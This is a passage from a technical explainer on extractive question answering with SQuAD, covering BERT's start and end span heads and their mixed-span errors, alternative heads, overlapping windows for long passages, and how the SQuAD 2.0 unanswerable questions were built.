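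The end probabilities depend on the start in Wang and Jiang's model, but not in BiDAF. For each pair of positions where the end does not come before the start, BiDAF multiplies the two probabilities, and it returns the pair with the highest product. A program can find this pair in a single pass through the passage by tracking the best start so far. On the hidden test set, BiDAF scored an EM of 68.0 and an F1 of 77.3, and an ensemble of 12 copies scored 73.3 and 81.1.

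### The BERT head

A *head* is a small layer that developers add to a pretrained encoder for a particular task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a head for SQuAD that consists of only two lists of numbers.

The input is a single sequence:

[CLS] question [SEP] passage [SEP]

The [CLS] token always comes first, and [SEP] is a separator. BERT also marks each token as belonging to the question or the passage. The encoder then computes a final vector Tᵢ for the token at position i. This vector has 1,024 numbers in BERT-large and 768 in the smaller BERT-base. The question is part of the input, so the vector for "Broncos" reflects the question as well as the words on both sides of "Broncos".

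The head consists of a start vector S and an end vector E, each as long as Tᵢ. The start logit of a token is the dot product S · Tᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The end logit is E · Tᵢ. Softmax turns each set of logits into probabilities:

P_start(i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

P_end(i) = exp(E · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(E · Tⱼ)

In the paper, the sums run over the words of the paragraph. In the code that Google AI Language (2018) released, they run over all 384 positions of the input, including the question and the padding added to short inputs. The model therefore also has to learn during training to give the question and padding positions low scores.

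For BERT-large, S and E contain 1,024 numbers each. The paper mentions only these two vectors, but the code also adds one constant, or bias, to every start logit and another to every end logit. This makes 2 × 1,024 + 2 = 2,050 new parameters, compared with about 340 million in the encoder. The two biases have no effect, because adding the same constant to all the start logits or all the end logits leaves the softmax unchanged and shifts the total of every candidate span equally.

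Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder along with the head. For each training question it reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which is high when the model gives the correct positions a low probability. If s and e are the correct start and end, the loss in Google's code is:

loss = −½ [log P_start(s) + log P_end(e)]

If the model gives the correct start a probability of 0.8 and the correct end 0.5, the negative logs of these probabilities are 0.22 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 0.46. BiDAF adds the two terms instead of averaging them.

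Unlike F1, this loss gives no partial credit. It penalizes probability on the token just before the correct start as much as probability on a token in another sentence. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) mentions a 2018 system that improved its F1 by about one point by adding F1 to its training as a reward.

Training also needs the correct start and end as token positions, but SQuAD's answers don't always line up with tokens. A comment in Google's code gives the example of a birth year, 1895, in the text "(1895-1943)." Splitting the passage at spaces leaves the whole bracket as one word, but BERT's tokenizer splits it further, and the code then searches for the tokens that match the answer exactly. This fails when a worker marked "Japan" inside "Japanese", because BERT keeps "Japanese" as a single token. The target then becomes the whole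 word.

On the development set, BiDAF scored 67.7 EM and 77.3 F1, BERT-base scored 80.8 and 88.5, and BERT-large scored 84.1 and 90.9. BERT's head is simpler than BiDAF's output layers, so the improvement must come from the encoder.

An experiment by Devlin and colleagues shows how much the start and end scores depend on context from both sides of a token. They pretrained a version of BERT-base in which each token's vector could use only the text to its left. Its F1 was 77.8, compared with 87.9 for a version that used both sides and was otherwise trained in the same way. In the one-sided model, the start score for "Denver" can't take into account the word "Broncos" that follows it. Adding an LSTM that ran over the tokens in both directions raised the one-sided model's F1 to 84.9, still below that of the two-sided version.

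### From scores to an answer

An input of 384 tokens has almost 74,000 possible spans. Google's code avoids scoring them all:

1. It takes the 20 highest start logits and the 20 highest end logits, which gives 400 pairs.
2. It discards a pair if either token is outside the passage, if the end comes before the start, or if the span is longer than 30 tokens.
3. It ranks the remaining pairs by the sum of their start and end logits.
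4. It converts the best pair back into text from the passage.

For a single input, ranking spans by the sum of their start and end logits gives the same order as ranking them by the product of the corresponding probabilities, because the logarithm of the product differs from the sum only by a constant. Passages that exceed the input limit need an extra check, which the next section explains.

Step 4 is tricky because the tokens are pieces of words, and the common "uncased" version of BERT has also converted them to lower case and stripped their accents. For example, the best span might be "steve smith" where the passage has "Steve Smith's" and the reference answer is "Steve Smith". The passage's "Steve Smith's" would not match the reference. The model's text would match, but this approach would fail for a name with an accent, since the official script leaves accents in place. The code therefore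 lines up the characters of the two versions and cuts "Steve Smith" out of the original passage. If it can't line them up, it returns the original words whole.

The code also saves up to 20 of the best answers for each question, with a probability for each. It applies softmax to the total scores of the saved answers only, so the probabilities add up to one even when the model has spread much of its probability over other spans. A figure of 60% therefore means that an answer is well ahead of the others on the list, not that it has a 60% chance of being right. If no pair passes the checks, which is very rare, the program for version 1.1 returns the word "empty" as its answer.

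The 30-token limit prevents the system from returning a longer answer in full. Google's code uses the limit anyway because the start and end predictions "are not conditioned on one another", according to a comment in the code.

### When the start and end come from different answers

Suppose the question is "Which team won Super Bowl 50?" and the passage contains the words "the Denver Broncos defeated the Carolina Panthers". A model that is unsure between the two teams might give "Denver" a start logit of 4.0 and "Carolina" 3.9, and give "Broncos" an end logit of 3.8 and "Panthers" 4.1. These are the four possible pairs:

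| Start | End | Total | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Panthers | 8.1 | 30% |
| Carolina | Panthers | 8.0 | 27% |
| Denver | Broncos | 7.8 | 22% |
| Carolina | Broncos | 7.7 | 20% |

The shares assume that all other tokens have negligible scores. The pair in the last row ends before it starts, so the code discards it. The winning span is "Denver Broncos defeated the Carolina Panthers", which does not answer the question. The length limit doesn't remove it because six tokens is far below the limit.

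The head can't represent that the answer is either one team or the other, because it scores starts and ends separately. In this example, half of the probability goes to combinations that no person would give. The highest total always comes from the highest-scoring start and the highest-scoring end. If those belong to different answers and the start comes first, the model returns both answers and everything between them. If the passage had named the Panthers first, the end would have come before the start, and the code would have returned "Carolina Panthers".

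Fajcik and colleagues found cases of this error in a BERT-base model. One question asks for the name of the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The passage contains "little boy" and, a sentence later, "fat man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The model's top-ranked span, with 33.3% of the probability, ran from "little boy" to "fat man". The correct answer came second with 32.2%.

The start and end of a span can also come from separate mentions of the same name. When asked which city's Marriott the Panthers stayed in, the model returned "San Jose State practice facility and stayed at the San Jose". In a milder form of the error, the span includes only one of a pair of quotation marks, which does not lower the official score.

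To estimate how common such errors are, Fajcik and colleagues examined 200 development questions on which this model and one that scores whole spans gave different answers. In ten of them, the model with independent scores returned a span covering several possible answers, which the whole-span model never did. The two models probably differed on somewhat more than a thousand questions, so the error would affect well under 1% of the development set. ALBERT, a stronger model, made this error a negligible number of times, presumably because it less often gives two answers similar scores.

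The length limit catches some of these errors. Without it, BERT's EM fell from 81.3 to 81.0 and ALBERT's from 88.6 to 88.4.

F1 understates this problem. If the reference is "Denver Broncos", the span from "Denver" to "Panthers" has an F1 of 0.57, while the wrong answer "Carolina Panthers" scores 0. An unsure model can therefore raise its F1 by returning a span that contains both candidates, although a person asking the question would find that answer useless. This makes EM the better score for judging whether a remedy works.

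### Making the end depend on the start

One remedy is to choose the end based on the start, as Wang and Jiang's model did. The probability of a span is then P(start) × P(end | start), where the second factor is the probability of the end given that start. Once the model has picked "Denver" as the start, it can give "Broncos" a high end score and "Panthers" a low one.

XLNet, ALBERT and ELECTRA, three pretrained models that followed BERT, use a head of this kind for some tasks. The head scores a possible end by joining that token's final vector to the start token's final vector and passing the result through a small network. If the network's middle layer is as wide as a large encoder, the network adds about two million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as BERT's head.

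During training, the head receives the correct start. For a new question, the correct start isn't available, so the head tries several. In Hugging Face's version of the model, documented in *XLNet*, the default settings keep five starts and five ends. Searching through these candidates slows the system down.

Researchers had adopted the conditional head with little evidence that it helped. Fajcik and colleagues tested it by training each version of BERT-base and ALBERT ten times and averaging the results. On SQuAD 1.1 with BERT, the conditional head had an EM of 81.2 and independent scores had 81.3. With ALBERT, both had 88.6.

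The problem seems to be that the model gives one start too much probability. In the conditional version of BERT, about 90% of the second- to fifth-ranked answers had the same start as the top answer, compared with 44% when start and end were scored independently. If nearly all the probability is on the wrong start, a better choice of end can't correct the answer. Fajcik and colleagues left out one normalisation step from ALBERT's official code, so their version may have been slightly weaker than the original. Still, XLNet's head probably contributes little to its advantage over BERT on SQuAD, since XLNet was also pretrained with a different method and on more than eight times as much text.

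### Scoring whole spans

A more direct solution is to give each span its own score. Lee, Salant and colleagues (2016) did this in *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* with a system called RaSoR. It joins the vectors of a span's first and last words and passes them through a small network to produce one score. A softmax then runs over all spans of up to 30 words, which gives 3,165 candidates for a 120-word passage.

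The small network is essential because it can learn that a certain start and a certain end don't belong together. If a span's score were still the sum of a start score and an end score, "Denver" to "Panthers" would still have the highest score, no matter how many spans the softmax covered.

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the answer, using the same encoder each time. These are the results on the development set:

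| What the model predicts | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| For each word, whether it is in the answer | 57.9 | 69.7 |
| For each word, whether it begins, continues or is outside the answer | 63.9 | 73.0 |
| Start and end independently | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| The whole span | 66.4 | 74.9 |

Whole-span scoring raised EM by 1.1 points and lowered F1 by 0.2. It was better at selecting exactly the right words, though it found the right part of the passage no more often. Its advantage grew with the length of the predicted answer.

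Fajcik and colleagues brought this idea to BERT with a simpler calculation. They transformed the start token's vector, then took the dot product of the result and the end token's vector. Used alone, this method raised BERT's EM on SQuAD 1.1 by only 0.02 points and lowered its F1 by 0.5. A *compound* method worked better. It trained the model on the whole-span loss and the two independent losses together, then used only the whole-span scores to choose the answer. This raised EM from 81.3 to 81.8 for BERT, or about 55 more questions answered exactly, and from 88.6 to 89.0 for ALBERT. Both EM gains were statistically significant. BERT's F1 fell by 0.1, and ALBERT's rose by about 0.1.

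The compound method prevents mixed spans, but it doesn't ensure that the model picks the right answer. One question asks how many species of birds and mammals live in the Amazon region, and the reference is "2,000". The model with independent scores returned a long span from "2,000" to "427", the number of mammal species. The compound model returned only "427", which is wrong. For nine of the ten mixed answers that Fajcik and colleagues found, the compound model returned one of the candidates, which either matched the reference completely or scored nothing. This explains how EM can rise while F1 stays the same or falls.

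On SQuAD 2.0, the compound method reduced BERT's EM from 73.9 to 73.5. It was better at extracting answers but worse at recognising unanswerable questions.

In this version, one pass through the training data took about 47 minutes and 4.2 gigabytes of memory with or without whole-span scoring, which developers have often avoided because they expected it to be slow. A more elaborate scoring network, like the one in RaSoR, took 76 minutes and 8.2 gigabytes.

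### Changing the pretraining instead

*SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps BERT's span-prediction head but changes how the encoder is pretrained. BERT hides 15% of the tokens and learns to restore them. It picks these tokens one at a time, so it may have to restore "Denver" with "Broncos" still visible next to it, which is easy. SpanBERT hides runs of one to ten whole words, 3.8 on average, so it may have to restore all of "Denver Broncos" from the rest of the sentence.

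SpanBERT is also trained on a *span boundary objective*. The model must predict each hidden word from the vectors of the visible tokens immediately before and after the gap, plus the word's position in it. This is meant to make the tokens at a span's edges carry information about its contents, which should suit a head that uses only the edges.

The hidden test set of SQuAD 1.1 gave these results:

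| Model | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's BERT | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| BERT as retrained by Joshi and colleagues | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| The same, pretrained on single long texts | 87.5 | 93.3 |
| SpanBERT | 88.8 | 94.6 |

All four models are the size of BERT-large. SpanBERT scores 4.5 EM points higher than Google's BERT. More careful training accounts for 2.2 of those points, and using one continuous stretch of text for each training example instead of two shorter ones accounts for another 1. Hiding spans and adding the boundary objective together account for the remaining 1.3.

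Most of that last gain seems to come from hiding spans. In a separate test on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, Joshi and colleagues found that hiding random spans instead of single tokens raised F1 from 83.8 to 85.4. Adding the boundary objective to a model already trained with hidden spans and single texts raised it only from 86.7 to 86.8. The objective added 2.7 points on coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing.

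These figures do not show whether SpanBERT returns fewer mixed spans, since it still scores starts and ends independently. But with a better encoder, two answers less often get similar scores, and the ALBERT results suggest that this prevents most mixed spans without any change to the head.

### Which head systems use now

The independent head has stayed in use longer than the alternatives. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) notes that most studies implicitly treated the start and end as independent during training. It made the same assumption to avoid listing every valid span, and found no loss of accuracy on questions like those in the training data.

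As far as public code shows, this is still the usual choice for extractive systems in 2025 and 2026. In Hugging Face's widely used software library, the question-answering versions of BERT and of newer encoders such as ModernBERT end in a single layer that gives each token a start logit and an end logit. The library also offers XLNet's conditional head. Generative models such as Claude and Gemini don't need a span head because they write their answers word by word.

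## How long passages are split into overlapping windows

BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, and Google AI Language's SQuAD program uses a default limit of 384. The question, the passage, the [CLS] token and two [SEP] tokens must all fit within that limit. If the passage is too long, the program cuts it into overlapping pieces called *windows*, puts the question in front of each one, and runs the model on each window. It then chooses one answer from the candidates in all the windows.

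The limit of 512 tokens comes from pretraining. BERT adds a vector to each token to mark its position in the input, and it learned these vectors for only 512 positions. Google's program stops with an error if a user sets a higher limit.

The default is probably lower to reduce computation. BERT's encoder compares every token with every other token, a step called *self-attention*, so doubling the input length quadruples the number of comparisons. An input of 384 tokens needs 44% fewer comparisons than one of 512.

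### Cutting up a passage

A 12-token question and the three special tokens take up 15 of the 384 positions, leaving 369 for the passage. The program keeps only the first 64 tokens of a question, so the passage always gets at least 317.

If the passage has 600 tokens, numbered 0 to 599, the first window covers tokens 0 to 368. The program then moves the starting point forward by the *document stride* (128 tokens by default) and again takes up to 369 tokens. It repeats this until a window reaches the end of the passage. The last column of the table shows what happens to an answer at tokens 365 to 372.

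| Window | Passage tokens | Length | Answer at 365–372 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–368 | 369 | first half only |
| 2 | 128–496 | 369 | complete |
| 3 | 256–599 | 344 | complete |

Each window shares 241 tokens with the next. Without this overlap, the second window would start at token 369, and no window would contain the whole answer. The overlap ensures that any answer of up to 242 tokens is complete in at least one window, and the program never returns an answer longer than 30 tokens. It also gives the model more text around an answer, such as an earlier sentence that explains who "she" is.

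The program splits the passage only because BERT cannot take 615 tokens in a single input. Splitting a passage of this size takes more computing, since three inputs of 384 tokens need about 442,000 comparisons, while a single input of 615 tokens would need about 378,000.

### What the model learns from each window

During training, every window needs a correct start and end position. The [CLS] token, the question and the first [SEP] token occupy the first 14 positions of each input, so the answer runs from position 251 to 258 in window 2 and from 123 to 130 in window 3. Both windows are used to train the model to find the same answer.

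Window 1 contains only half of the answer. When a window contains only part of the answer or none of it, Google's code keeps the window and sets both the start and the end to position 0, the [CLS] token. The comment directly above this code incorrectly says that the program discards such windows because "there is nothing to predict".

A model trained on version 1.1, where every question has an answer, therefore still gets a few inputs whose correct output is "no answer". When the model answers version 1.1 questions, the program rejects any span outside the passage, including the [CLS] token, so the model can't give that output. In version 2.0, the same label also marks unanswerable questions, and the program has to combine the "no answer" scores of several windows, as a later section explains.

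Hugging Face's tutorial *Question answering* labels windows in the same way. Its example splits a passage about a university campus into four windows, using inputs of 100 tokens and an overlap of 50. The question asks who the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared to at Lourdes in 1858, and the answer, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", appears only in the last two windows. The first two get the [CLS] label, although the second ends just before the name, after the words "where the Virgin".

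### Which window's scores count

A token in an overlap gets different logits in each window, because the text around it differs. Google's program uses the scores from the window with the *maximum context* for that token. For each window, it counts the tokens to the left and to the right and takes the smaller number. The window where this number is largest wins. These are the counts for token 300, which appears in all three windows:

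| Window | Tokens to the left | Tokens to the right | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 172 | 196 | 172 |
| 3 | 44 | 299 | 44 |

The program therefore accepts an answer that starts at token 300 only from window 2. It uses the smaller number because the total is a poor guide to where a token lies in a window. Token 300 has 368 neighbours in both windows, but it is much closer to the edge in window 1. The code also adds a hundredth of a point for each token in the window, so it chooses the longer window if two tie.

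Under this rule, answers that start at tokens 0 to 248 must come from window 1, those that start at tokens 249 to 376 from window 2, and the rest from window 3. The answer at tokens 365 to 372 must therefore come from window 2. Window 3 also contains the whole answer, but the program ignores that copy even if it scores higher.

The program applies this rule only to the start token. If an answer runs from token 375 to 379, its start belongs to window 2 and its end to window 3. The program takes both logits from window 2 and accepts the span. If it also checked the end token, it would reject the span in both windows and could never return that answer.

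Checking only the start is safe with the default settings. Even at the boundary between two windows' shares, a start token has at least 120 tokens after it in its own window, which is more than enough for a 30-token answer.

Hugging Face's tutorial omits the rule. Its code collects the candidates from all windows and returns the one with the highest total score, so the same span can appear in the list twice with different scores.

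### The two meanings of stride

In Google's code, the stride is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next. In Hugging Face's software library, it is the overlap. The library's documentation, Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, describes the value as "the number of overlapping tokens". The two are related as follows:

overlap = passage tokens per window − distance between window starts

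With an overlap of 128, the windows in the example start 369 − 128 = 241 tokens apart. The 600-token passage is then split into only two windows, tokens 0 to 368 and 241 to 599, and only the second contains the whole answer, at tokens 365 to 372.

Raising the stride produces fewer windows with less overlap in Google's code, but more windows with more overlap in Hugging Face's library. No single stride in Hugging Face's library reproduces Google's windows for all questions, because the value needed depends on the question's length. It is 241 for a 12-token question and 233 for a 20-token one.

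The question-answering script by Hugging Face (2020) passes its document stride to the tokenizer as an overlap. This is easy to miss because the script kept Google's option name, its default of 128 and its description as the stride "between chunks". Setting the document stride to 128 in both programs therefore does not produce the same windows. Xu and Zhang, two Stanford students, ran into this problem in a course project and report in *Robust Question Answering* that the windows described in their course handout did not match the ones the tokenizer produced.

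A stride that is too large can do more damage, because it can leave gaps between windows. Google's program prevents this by never moving forward by more than the length of the current window. In *Add assert for doc_stride, max_seq_length and max_query_length*, bartekkuncer (2022) pointed out that GluonNLP, another language-processing library, had no such safeguard. If a user lowered the input limit to 128 tokens and left the stride at 128, the library dropped parts of every long passage without warning. With a 12-token question, for example, the first window would end at token 112 and the second would start at 128, so the model would never receive the 15 tokens in between. The proposed fix stops the program when the stride is too large for the window.

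### How many SQuAD questions need splitting

Hugging Face's tutorial gives the number of questions in SQuAD 1.1 and the number of windows they produce when each window holds at most 384 tokens and consecutive windows overlap by 128.

| Set | Questions | Windows | Extra windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,599 | 88,729 | 1,130 (1.3%) |
| Development | 10,570 | 10,822 | 252 (2.4%) |

Every question that needs splitting adds at least one window, so splitting affects at most 1.3% of the training questions and 2.4% of the development questions. Relative to its size, the development set has almost twice as many extra windows as the training set, so very long passages are, if anything, more common there. The tutorial concludes that the development passages are a bit shorter because the set has few extra windows, but this doesn't account for the set being much smaller.

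Google's stride would cut the longest passages into more windows, but it would not change which questions need more than one window. Windowing can have only a small effect on a SQuAD score, because a system that got every such question in the development set wrong would lose at most 2.4 points of EM.

The choice of stride makes no visible difference to published results. The tutorial's BERT-base model, with an overlap of 128, reached an EM of 81.2 and an F1 of 88.7, compared with 80.8 and 88.5 in the original BERT paper. *Making Neural Machine Reading Comprehension Faster* (2019), which used Google's default settings, reports an F1 of 88.3. These runs also differed in other ways, such as the number of passes through the training data, so gaps this small can't be attributed to the windows.

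### Why scores from different windows are hard to compare

After the maximum-context rule removes some candidates, Google's program ranks the rest by the sum of their start and end logits, regardless of which window they come from. This ranking is sound within one window, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it works across windows.

Span totals from different windows may not be comparable, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Training therefore controls the differences between logits in the same window, but not their overall level. Suppose the best span in window A has a total of 8 and the best span in window B has 6. Adding 3 to every start logit in window B would not affect the training loss, but it would raise the total of that window's best span to 9, higher than the best in window A.

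Comparing probabilities instead of logits doesn't solve this, because the probabilities in each window add up to one. A poor span can get a high probability if the rest of its window is even less relevant.

Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, studied this problem with separate paragraphs of the same document, using a pre-BERT neural network. They suggest that a second cause is training only on paragraphs that contain the answer. A model trained this way can learn to pick any phrase of the right type, and may do so with great confidence when the answer is missing. When asked how many tree species there are in the rainforest, their model gave a higher confidence score to "1,160,000", an area in square miles from one paragraph, than to the correct "1,100" from another.

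### Shared normalisation

Clark and Gardner's remedy is to train the model on several paragraphs of a document together, including some without the answer. The network still processes each paragraph separately, but the softmax runs over the tokens of all of them. The probability that the answer starts at token a of paragraph p becomes:

P_start(a, p) = exp(s_ap) / Σⱼ Σᵢ exp(s_ij)

s_ap is the start logit of that token, and the sums run over every token i of every paragraph j in the group. The same calculation applies to the end of the answer span.

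Suppose a paragraph has two tokens, with start logits of 4 for the correct start and 1 for the other token. A second paragraph has no answer, and its two tokens have start logits of 6 and 3. With a separate softmax for each paragraph, the correct start has a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05, so training barely changes the logits. With a softmax shared across both paragraphs, the probability is 0.11 and the loss is 2.18, so training lowers the logits in the second paragraph and raises the correct one.

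A shared softmax helps only through its effect on training. When the model answers a new question, the softmax divides every candidate's exponentiated score by the same number, so it ranks the candidates as the raw logits do.

Clark and Gardner compared shared normalisation with three other training methods. One joined the paragraphs into a single text, one gave the model a "no answer" option for each paragraph, and one used a sigmoid function, which scores each token on its own instead of against the others. They first tested all of them on the standard version 1.1 development set, where the system gets the right paragraph:

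| Training method | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 80.8 |
| "No answer" option | 71.5 | 80.7 |
| Joined paragraphs | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Shared normalisation | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| Sigmoid | 70.3 | 79.1 |

Shared normalisation lowers the score by about half a point here, where the model has no paragraphs to compare. Clark and Gardner also tested the models when the system knew only which article a question came from. They gave the models a growing number of paragraphs from that article, starting with those whose words best matched the question. The ordinary model got worse with more than two paragraphs. The model with shared normalisation reached an F1 of 72.4 and an EM of 64.1 with 15 paragraphs, and it was the only one that did not lose accuracy with large numbers of paragraphs.

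Its F1 was still about eight points lower than with the right paragraph, partly because some questions make sense only with the paragraph they were written about. Clark and Gardner examined 500 training questions and found that 10% of them, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", had this problem.

BERT has the same problem. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-passage BERT*, used the questions from SQuAD 1.1 but had the system search all of English Wikipedia for the answers. A search program retrieved 100 short passages per question, a second BERT model ranked them, and the reader looked for the answer in the best 30. Training the reader with shared normalisation, and otherwise the same settings, raised its EM from 45.4 to 51.2 and its F1 from 52.5 to 59.0.

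The ordinary reader in this experiment had learned to choose the [CLS] token in passages without the answer, just as Google's program trains BERT to do on windows without the answer. But its F1 still fell sharply as the number of passages grew when it relied on its own scores alone. The [CLS] labels evidently aren't enough to make scores comparable across passages. They teach the model to score [CLS] above any span in the same passage, but they don't keep the logits at a consistent level from one passage to the next.

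Leaving out the softmax only at prediction time does not solve the problem either. Mozannar, El Hajal and colleagues (2019) did this in *Neural Arabic Question Answering* so that their BERT reader could compare answers across documents. This avoids forcing the probabilities in each document to add up to one, but training still does not determine the level of the logits.

Shared normalisation matters much less for the windows of a single SQuAD passage. Neighbouring windows share about two thirds of their text with Google's default settings, few questions need more than one window, and all the windows are about the same subject. This may be why Google's program does not use it.

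### How much the overlap matters in longer texts

The clearest measurement of overlap also comes from Wang and colleagues. They first cut Wikipedia articles into non-overlapping pieces of different lengths. Pieces of 100 words gave a slightly higher EM (35.7) than single sentences (34.8), 50-word pieces (35.5) or 200-word pieces (34.8). When they started a new 100-word piece every 50 words, so that each shared half its words with the next, EM rose from 35.7 to 40.4 and F1 from 45.7 to 49.8.

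Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that answers near a boundary lose surrounding text when the pieces don't overlap. That is plausible, but the overlap also changed which pieces the search program could choose from, so part of the gain may come from the search rather than the reader. Boundaries are also far more frequent with 100-word pieces than with BERT's usual windows. A gain of this size is not possible on ordinary SQuAD, where at most 2.4% of the development questions involve a boundary.

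Xu and Zhang varied both the input length and the overlap. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SQuAD and two other datasets with 50,000 questions each, plus 127 questions from each of three unfamiliar datasets, and tested it on more questions from those three. These are the results on the validation set:

| Input limit | Overlap | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 128 | 35.9 | 51.5 |
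| 512 | 128 | 36.9 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 38.5 | 53.7 |

These figures only weakly support Xu and Zhang's conclusion that accuracy improves significantly with longer inputs. With an overlap of 128, the 1,024-token model did slightly worse than the 512-token one. It improved only with the larger overlap, which Xu and Zhang suggest may be because more training windows then contained the complete answer. The evidence for this is also weak, because the 3.4-point gain from the larger overlap amounts to 13 questions if the validation set had 382, a size that fits all the EM figures.

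### Encoders that accept longer inputs

DistilBERT has the same 512-token limit as BERT, so to reach 1,024 tokens, Xu and Zhang replaced its self-attention with that of Longformer, a model designed for long documents. Longformer compares each passage token only with nearby tokens and the question, but compares the question tokens with every token. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the length of the text, not with its square. Xu and Zhang repeated the existing position vectors to cover positions beyond 512.

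Their counts also show that SQuAD requires little extra length. With a limit of 384 tokens and an overlap of 128, no SQuAD question in their training data needed more than four windows, which together cover about 1,100 passage tokens.

Newer encoders accept much longer inputs. ModernBERT, released in December 2024, accepts 8,192 tokens, so it can process any SQuAD passage whole. Current generative models accept even longer texts. With these models, SQuAD passages need no stride, maximum-context rule or comparison between windows. A developer who runs one of them through an older script may still split passages unintentionally, because Hugging Face's script has a default limit of 384 tokens.

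## How the unanswerable questions of version 2.0 were written

A system can do well on version 1.1 without checking that the text supports its answer, because every question has an answer in its passage. If a passage names only one company, the system can return that name for "What company was founded in 1992?" without looking for the date.

Rajpurkar and colleagues added 53,775 unanswerable questions in version 2.0, so a system now has to determine whether its best span answers the question.

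### Two requirements

It is easy to write a question that a passage doesn't answer, such as one about chess for a passage about oxygen, but a system could reject such questions just by counting shared words. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore required each new question to be relevant to the topic of its passage. They also required the passage to contain a *plausible answer*, a span of the type that the question asks for. Otherwise a system could abstain from a question that asks for a company simply because the passage mentions none.

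One crowdworker wrote an unanswerable question about a passage from the article on the Endangered Species Act. The passage lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage doesn't name the treaty, but a system that looks for the name of a law near the words "1937 treaty" will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the worker marked as the plausible answer.

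Earlier collections did not meet both requirements. In one dataset built for extracting facts from text, 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer. People wrote NewsQA's questions after seeing only a summary of each news article, so some questions had no answer in the full text. These made up only 9.5% of the total, and some were mislabeled.

### How the workers wrote them

Workers again used Daemo, and each task covered one whole article. For each paragraph, a worker wrote up to five questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention people, places or things from the paragraph, and the worker highlighted a plausible answer. The suggested pace was seven minutes per paragraph and the pay was $10.50 an hour, up from four minutes and $9 for the original questions.

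The screen also showed the paragraph's existing questions from version 1.1, so that the new questions would resemble the old ones. The instructions in the tutorial were to pick one of these questions and change it. The tutorial's example starts from "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" and replaces the UN agency with "the local government", which the paragraph also mentions. The original answer becomes the plausible answer.

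Many of the finished questions fit this pattern. *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) paired unanswerable questions with answerable ones when the plausible answer to the first was the same span as the real answer to the second. The resulting 20,240 pairs cover 41% of the public unanswerable questions. On average, 3.5 insertions, deletions or replacements turn one question of a pair into the other. The paper kept the closest match when a span had several, so the remaining unanswerable questions probably differ more from anything in version 1.1.

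Rajpurkar and colleagues removed all questions from workers who had written 25 or fewer on an article, because people who had trouble with the task tended to quit early. They applied the same filter to the old answerable questions. The articles stayed in the same sets as in version 1.1, with these results:

| Set | Articles | Articles with unanswerable questions | Questions | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
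| Training | 442 | 285 | 130,319 | 43,498 (33.4%) |
| Development | 35 | 35 | 11,873 | 5,945 (50.1%) |
| Test | 28 | 28 | 8,862 | 4,332 (48.9%) |

Unanswerable questions make up about a third of the training set but about half of the development and test sets, because the training set includes 157 articles with no unanswerable questions and the other two sets exclude such articles. Abstaining is therefore correct less often in training than in testing, which matters for the abstention threshold described in the next section.

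Version 2.0 dropped 13 of the 48 articles in the development set. According to Stanford University's list, these include the articles on Super Bowl 50, *Doctor Who* and chloroplasts, but not those on the Black Death and computational complexity theory. The number of answerable development questions fell from 10,570 to 5,928, so even a score on the answerable questions alone can't be compared directly with a version 1.1 score.

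### What makes the questions unanswerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set by hand.

| Type | Share | Question | What the passage has instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, number or date swapped | 21% | What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report? | the projection in the third report |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests? | an extinction that let rainforests spread |
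| Mutual exclusion | 15% | What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally? | a service that was free on one condition |
| Negation added or removed | 9% | What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced? | functions that pharmacies do outsource |
| Impossible condition | 4% | After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good? | a battle after which they came back |
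| Other cases with no answer implied | 24% | Who discovered Y. pestis? | who linked the bacterium to the Black Death |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

In *SQuAD2-CR*, Lee, Hwang and Cho (2020) labelled a much larger set of 16,403 unanswerable questions and found a different mix. Of the 3,106 from the development set, 44% had a swapped entity or number, about twice the share in the first sample, and only 12% fell into a "no information" class that combines the impossible conditions with the other cases. The difference is probably due to the labelling method, because the labellers saw each question, where possible, next to an answerable one with the same span, which makes a swapped word easy to spot. The project's web page, *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset*, adds 33,040 labels that a program produced from the human ones. Together, the two sets of labels cover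 every public unanswerable question.

Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted 230 development questions into categories. About 21% were "entity salad", questions that jumble real or invented names and that no text could answer, such as one about an infinite hierarchy and "NQ-complete" problems. Another 21% rested on a false premise, such as one asking when a correlation is positive, although the passage describes it as strictly negative. Yatskar notes that people are unlikely to ask some of these questions unless they already know the passage well.

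### Wrong labels

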